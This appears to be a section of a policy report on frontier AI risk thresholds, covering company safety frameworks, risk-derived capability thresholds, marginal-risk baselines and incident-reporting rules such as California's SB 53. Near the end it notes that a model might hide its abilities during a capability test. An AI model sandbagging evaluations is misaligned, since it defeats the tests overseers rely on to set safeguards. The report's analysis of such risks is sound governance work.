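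Some thresholds have also become vaguer. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft framework. Its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking skill.

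The assessment covers companies' published documents, not their practices, and companies get credit for making a commitment whether or not it is a good one. Some scores are matters of judgement, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3, published in February 2026, moved away from the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The zeros for quantified tolerance are harder to dispute than most other scores, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

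### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies keep capability thresholds but use risk thresholds to decide where to set them. A company would set a limit on risk, model how the AI system could cause harm, and then identify the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a chemical attack that kills 1,000 or more people. It expects five groups a year to attempt such an attack with the model's help. It uses past attacks and expert judgement to estimate how much the model would help each group at each of three scores on a chemistry benchmark.

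| Benchmark score | Increase in each group's chance of success | Increase in yearly probability | Share of the added risk that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 | none |
| 70% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 60% |
| 90% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 | 96% |

The capability threshold should lie between scores of 50% and 70%. The calculation also sets a target for the safeguards, which the existing frameworks don't do. With a graded bound, the company would repeat the calculation for each severity cut-off, such as attacks that kill a million people, and use the strictest result.

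This method would make thresholds for different dangers comparable. Without it, a company could unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, because nothing relates a hacking test to a biology test. The company would also have to account for the number of dangers it covers. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rules for rocket launches, which once limited the risks from debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

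The weak point is the estimates. If fifty groups a year attempted an attack instead of five, a model with a score of 50% would already exceed the limit, and one with a score of 70% would need safeguards that removed 96% of the added risk. A company has little evidence about the number of groups. This is the main reason why Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on risk thresholds alone. They give two further reasons besides the incentive to produce low estimates:

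- A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its developer can neither foresee all the consequences nor fairly answer for all of them.
- Someone has to decide how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds.

Neither reason supports leaving the limit unstated. A company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, so it has made these judgements whether or not it writes them down. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set the limits.

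They also suggest ways to use a risk threshold without making it a strict rule. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto. Or it might have to run more thorough tests, perhaps with outside evaluators.

### Pairs of likelihood and severity

Caputo and colleagues come closer to a graded bound. Their memo reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and it includes example pairs of likelihood and severity:

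| | Might be acceptable | Might be unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively insignificant harm | 85% chance | 95% chance |
| Serious harm | 1% chance | 5% chance |

These pairs set a stricter probability limit for more severe harm. They are only illustrations, and they do not define serious harm or state the period the probabilities cover. The risk also accumulates across companies. If 100 independent systems each had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 63%. Caputo and colleagues recognise that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, and they want companies to use standard methods so that governments can calculate the total.

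They prefer tiers based on the probability of a given amount of harm when the risk can be quantified. They think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because it has established risk methods and a record of past attacks, and because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. For risks that can't be quantified, they would use scenarios, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. They would use capability tiers only as a last resort.

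Scenario tiers depend on someone thinking of the right scenarios. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It also notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and cover systems with narrow uses. Because evidence is scarce, recommendations on intolerable risk from the University of California, Berkeley (2025) aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" across eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination.

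### Drift from marginal-risk baselines

Even a numerical limit can become weak if it applies only to marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime. They think the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should be a world without AI, a world with competitors' current systems, or one that includes the systems competitors are expected to release.

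Suppose the yearly probability of a certain attack is 2 in 10,000 without AI, and each new model may add 1 in 10,000 to the risk from everything already available. After ten models that each add the full amount, the probability is 12 in 10,000, six times the original, although every model complied. If the limit were instead measured against the risk without AI, the second model would have exceeded it.

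Several companies have adopted baselines that depend on their competitors. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, and Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company consider risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

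The companies have a reason for such clauses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body cited by Stelling and colleagues, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage while their rivals carry on. A company that holds back alone may also prevent little harm if others already offer the same capability. But these points support a shared limit more than a moving baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that without a shared limit, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

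### How incident rules misjudge severity

Severity tiers also determine which incidents developers must report. Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten cases. The criteria include the MIT five-level severity scale. An incident normally has to reach level 4 and spread across borders to be escalated, but a few dangers, such as help with making a chemical weapon, trigger escalation even if no harm has occurred. Five of the ten cases led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response.

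The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but not for harm that builds up from many small events. In one case, users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image by itself would be level 2 or 3. In another, OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the scale has no way to combine categories.

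Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases after grouping the separate events. They say the images reach level 4 or 5 in aggregate, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that neither case reached level 4 in any category. The result seems to depend more on their judgement than on the scale. They also chose the cases and designed the criteria, so the study identifies kinds of error but can't show how common they are.

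California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together, so a developer could stay below the cut-off by reporting one harm as many small incidents. European rules for financial firms deal with this by requiring firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues describe a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both of California's cut-offs.

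Some rules also make reporting depend on harm that a developer may never see. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, must be reported only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer may discover the theft without learning what the thieves did with the model. International health rules avoid this delay for smallpox by requiring notification of even a single case.

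For continuous harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and escalating when it rises abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud this way. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things. A rule based only on changes would permit whatever level of harm existed when monitoring began, so it would also need an absolute limit.

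### The case for keeping capability tiers

Capability tiers are still easier to check than risk limits, because an outsider can repeat a capability test. To check a company's risk estimate, a regulator has to examine every assumption behind it and, according to Koessler and colleagues, may have to produce a separate estimate. For the rarest harms, neither side could gather enough trials to settle a disagreement.

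Capability tiers also allow companies to act before anyone has been hurt. A rule such as "if the model can design a toxin, these safeguards must be in place" is like the deterministic requirement that a reactor survive a broken pipe, because neither depends on an estimate of how likely the event is. When a disaster could be irreversible, safeguards are needed before there have been enough incidents to estimate its probability.

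This argument applies only to tiers that someone can test. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies, and eight scored 10% or less for expressing capability thresholds in numbers. Many rely instead on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". A model might also hide its abilities during a test, so a company needs a safety margin below the threshold.

Companies could keep their capability tiers and publish the size and probability of harm they assume for each one. The numbers would be rough, and a regulator would be unwise to enforce them strictly. But readers could see whether Anthropic accepts a lower probability of disaster at CB-2 than at CB-1, and whether OpenAI's Critical level for hacking carries roughly the same risk as its Critical level for biology.
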